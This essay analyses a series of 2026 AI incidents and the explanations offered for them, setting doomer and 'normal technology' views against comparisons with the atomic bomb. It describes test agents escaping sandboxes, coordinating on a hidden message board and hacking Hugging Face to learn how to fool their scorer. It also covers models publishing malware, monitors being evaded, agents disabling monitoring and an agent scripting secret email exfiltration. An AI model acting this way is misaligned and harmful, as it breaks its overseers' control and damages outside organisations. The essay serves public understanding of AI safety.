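In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym, each in a sandbox, a virtual computer that OpenAI had meant to seal off from the others and from the internet. The agents found ways to leave one another messages and get online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face found that the agents had gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

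OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT‑5.6 Sol, which was already on sale to the public.

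The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Within hours the agents had a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and inferred that an automatic scorer would check how they had got their answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so they could fool it. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions as a motive, though it also reports that many agents went on for days after they had the answer. The scorer OpenAI actually used did not check how agents got their answers, so they gained nothing from the attack.

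Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That fits the motive, but it makes the agents sound more innocent than they were. Their chains of thought (the text a model writes while it works) show that many recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and then joined in.

Reward hacking alone does not explain why some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. OpenAI had trained agents to work together on other tasks, and suspects that this cooperation carried over. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it, but a few refused and wrote that it was unethical. Most of the agents were copies of one model, so the differences between those copies must come from what each had read and done beforehand, and from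 chance.

OpenAI also made avoidable mistakes. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. When heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service on 4 July, the security staff rebuilt it without knowing about the messages, and the tests resumed. OpenAI had software that monitors chains of thought for misbehaviour but did not run it on these tests. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure under the instructions and controls that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

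The outside investigation has limits. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confined it to 7 to 13 July, and its terms excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The investigators took no payment, but they had more material than they could read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT‑5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it.

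### What misconfiguration leaves out

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. In the incident where the models behaved worst, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software around a model, and alignment is how far the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

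Anthropic withdrew much of that judgement in a later and longer assessment, which added a fourth incident from January. The earlier judgement had relied on the models' chains of thought, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Researchers then reran the models from points partway through the records and changed the evidence they were given. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had found it encouraging that a second model stopped by itself after working out that its target was real, but that model carried on in most reruns.

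Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been disconnected from the internet, and it is probably right. But the open connection explains how a model could reach a stranger's computer, not what it did there. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent. If these rates held outside the simulation and testers left 100 such tests open by mistake, there would be about 80 attacks with Mythos 5 and 30 with a newer model. With 50 tests left open, there would be about 40 and 15. The number of attacks depends on both the testers' mistake and the model's training, so proving that one contributed does not rule out the other.

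These reruns let researchers apply the substitution test in a way that historians of the bomb can't, by putting one model in many situations or many models in the same situation. The results suggest that both the model and the situation matter. The main weakness of the reruns is that a model may behave differently when a situation looks simulated.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. In this case, according to Anthropic, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. Less is known about a case at Google. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* briefly describes a Gemini model that got out of a misconfigured sandbox in May and broke into three companies' systems.

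In October a research company, Trajectory Labs, deliberately set up a very similar situation. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian blog post based on a report by BleepingComputer, describes how the company asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and told them repeatedly never to stop. About 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, which runs the real test. Some impersonated its staff, and some returned to the live site after the researchers had moved them to a copy. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. If the identification is right, models from different makers behaved in similar ways when their tasks had no permitted solution, which favours a structural explanation over one specific to a single company.

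### The incidents and their explanations

| Incident | Error | Trained behaviour | Competitive haste | Anyone's character | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI agents and Hugging Face** | Staff did not act on signs from May; nobody monitored the test | Cheating and unauthorised messaging became more common during training | California alleges that growth came before safety | California blames the company's culture, not one person | Why OpenAI left the test unmonitored; how training produced the behaviour |
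| **Anthropic's four incidents** | Open internet connection; no stated limits on targets | Biased reading of evidence; recklessness | Staff built training tasks faster than they could check them | No published evidence | The root cause; METR's findings |
| **UK AI Security Institute** | Testers gave access on purpose, so not an accidental connection | The same model as in Anthropic's most worrying case | The Institute sells no models, though Anthropic does | No published evidence | What limits the testers had set |
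| **Google's Gemini, May** | Misconfigured sandbox | The model guessed passwords and used exposed credentials | No published evidence | No published evidence | Nearly everything else |
| **Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI** | Researchers ran an impossible task against a live site | Agents looked for ways round each barrier | No published evidence | No published evidence | Which model the agents used |

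The evidence that competition made AI companies rush is weak. Anthropic admits that by the spring of 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them. It then stopped changing the tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. This shows that Anthropic rushed, but not that rivals were the cause, since a company may also rush to please customers or because its researchers are absorbed in the work. The evidence would be much stronger if internal messages showed that someone had proposed monitoring the OpenAI test and a manager had refused for lack of time.

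California's lawsuit may bring such messages to light. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. He explained the attack in two ways. In the complaint, as quoted in Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, he called it "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's choice to test dangerous models without proper oversight. This is a decision explanation. In a statement, he blamed an "internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety. This resembles a character explanation, but it is also partly structural because new employees inherit a company's culture.

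OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026)). The other incidents support his point to some extent, though a structural explanation is convenient for OpenAI, as it was for von Neumann. It also doesn't account for the warning signs that OpenAI's own staff had seen. Xinhua reports a further allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of those cases public. No court has ruled on any of this, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 cases are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

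Perrow would warn against blaming only whoever configured the sandbox. In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, the security expert Bruce Schneier offers a simpler rule for assigning responsibility, which is that the owner of a dog that bites someone can't plead that "the dog went rogue". In many places, the owner must pay even if they weren't careless. Schneier's rule settles who should pay for the damage but doesn't explain what caused it.

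### Whether it matters who builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the strongest structural claim about AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if any group builds a superhuman AI with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone. They think the builder's intentions and competence make almost no difference, which implies that the first half of the substitution test will give the same result for every developer.

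Yudkowsky and Soares start from how developers make these systems. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a model performs well, and nobody understands most of the result. Training a model to succeed at hard tasks also makes it persistent, since systems that keep looking for ways around obstacles succeed more often. But the model may end up pursuing something its trainers didn't intend. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and produced people who enjoy sweet things and use contraception. They argue that a superhuman system with unintended aims would find uses for the world's energy and materials, and that hardly any such aims would be best served by leaving humans alive. People could not correct the mistake afterwards, because the system would be more capable than they are and would stop them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international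 ban on building superhuman systems.

Critics object most often to the comparison with evolution. Developers can inspect models, test them in simulations and retrain them when something goes wrong, whereas nothing inspected or tested human brains in this way as they evolved. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that these methods work only on systems too weak to defeat them, and that developers would get no second chance after a failure with a stronger one. Imprecise training is also not enough to establish their conclusion, because a model could turn out slightly different from what its makers wanted without having aims that require everybody's death.

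On their account, incidents like those of 2026 should happen at any company that trains capable agents, and they did happen at several. The agents' persistence also fits this account, as does an event that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, in which an agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions. If so, safety training produced behaviour its designers did not intend.

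But the companies involved use similar methods and hire from the same pool of people, so they are not independent tests. Anthropic also found no sign that its models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks, and the OpenAI agents, although they cooperated, were mostly trying to pass an exam. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that the early stages would look like this. Falling rates of misbehaviour in more capable models would be evidence against their view, and Anthropic's drop from 80 to 30 percent is some evidence of such a fall. But in those tests the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the lower rate may not carry over to real systems.

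### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and reject the idea that it determines its own future. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the products companies build on them, and other organisations' much slower adoption of those products. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, which would leave time for laws, insurance and safety practices to develop.

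They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is what people allow it to affect. A very capable model with few permissions can do little damage, so they recommend ordinary protections such as limited access, monitoring and audits, rather than relying on the model to have the right aims. They think keeping AI in a few hands, as governments try to do with nuclear weapons, would create single points of failure.

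Their view that AI is a normal technology predicts accidents where organisations leave out ordinary controls, and fewer once they add them. OpenAI's finding that standard controls made infrastructure attacks over 100 times less likely strongly supports this. California's suit also fits their view, since courts have dealt with dangerous factories in much the same way.

The incidents are harder to reconcile with the idea that slow adoption gives society time. Nobody outside OpenAI had adopted the model that attacked Hugging Face, yet the damage reached that company within days. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that running tens of thousands of agents is a form of deployment, and that OpenAI gave them more power than it realised. That is fair, but it means that slow adoption elsewhere does not protect anyone from what happens inside the laboratories.

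They differ most from Yudkowsky and Soares over whether controls will keep working. Anthropic found that one set of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's complaint also cites OpenAI's own reports that internal agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. But Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in all its tests. If companies have to keep replacing controls that models have learned to defeat, the normal-technology view will look weaker, even if no incident is more serious than a burglary.

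### AI and the atomic bomb

People often compare AI with the bomb, but the two differ in ways that change which explanation of harm is the most plausible.

The Manhattan Project had one customer and one chain of command, whereas several private companies are building advanced AI, and they need investors. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly in the largest such sale ever, while its chief executive was calling for slower progress. This strengthens the structural explanation, because a director who ignores commercial pressure may lose funding to one who doesn't. A government at war can also order its own laboratory to stop work, but no single AI company can order its rivals to do so.

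A bomb has essentially one use, so its makers could foresee what it would do. A general-purpose model can translate a letter or attack a server, and the harm depends much more on who gives it which tools and instructions. It is therefore more plausible to explain particular harms by people's decisions than it was for the bomb. The technology is also harder to give up, because a ban would take away useful applications such as translation, and this supports a structural explanation of why it spreads.

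Copying an AI model is far easier than copying a nuclear bomb. A country that stole the design of the Nagasaki weapon still needed plutonium and the industry to make it, but anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can run it on rented computers. One maker's care matters less once others have the model. If three organisations each have a 5 percent chance of a serious lapse in a year, independently of one another, the chance that at least one has a lapse is 14 percent. With twenty equally careful organisations, it is 64 percent. This concern applies mainly after the first copy gets out, because training a leading model from scratch takes huge data centres, which governments can find and regulate much as they do enrichment plants.

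Most Americans first heard of the atomic bomb after it had destroyed Hiroshima. AI companies, by contrast, sell their models to the public, so users, journalists and regulators can find faults early and complain about them. This strengthens decision explanations, because a company that goes ahead after public warnings can't claim it didn't know about the problems. But the openness is only partial, since the public had never seen the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and outsiders know about its conduct mostly from material that OpenAI selected.

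The last difference from 1945 is that AI models now help to design their successors, which no bomb ever did. Researchers from METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found its models improving at roughly 1.9 times their rate before October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI, while human researchers remained in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These findings concern one company's benchmark scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

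If the trend continues, each model will speed up work on the next, which will strengthen the claim that the technology drives its own development. For now, people decide whether to start each training run and how much of the work to hand over to models. Those choices matter more than similar choices about any single bomb did, because a model that cheats could pass its faults on to the systems it helps build, and fewer people will have read the work closely enough to notice.
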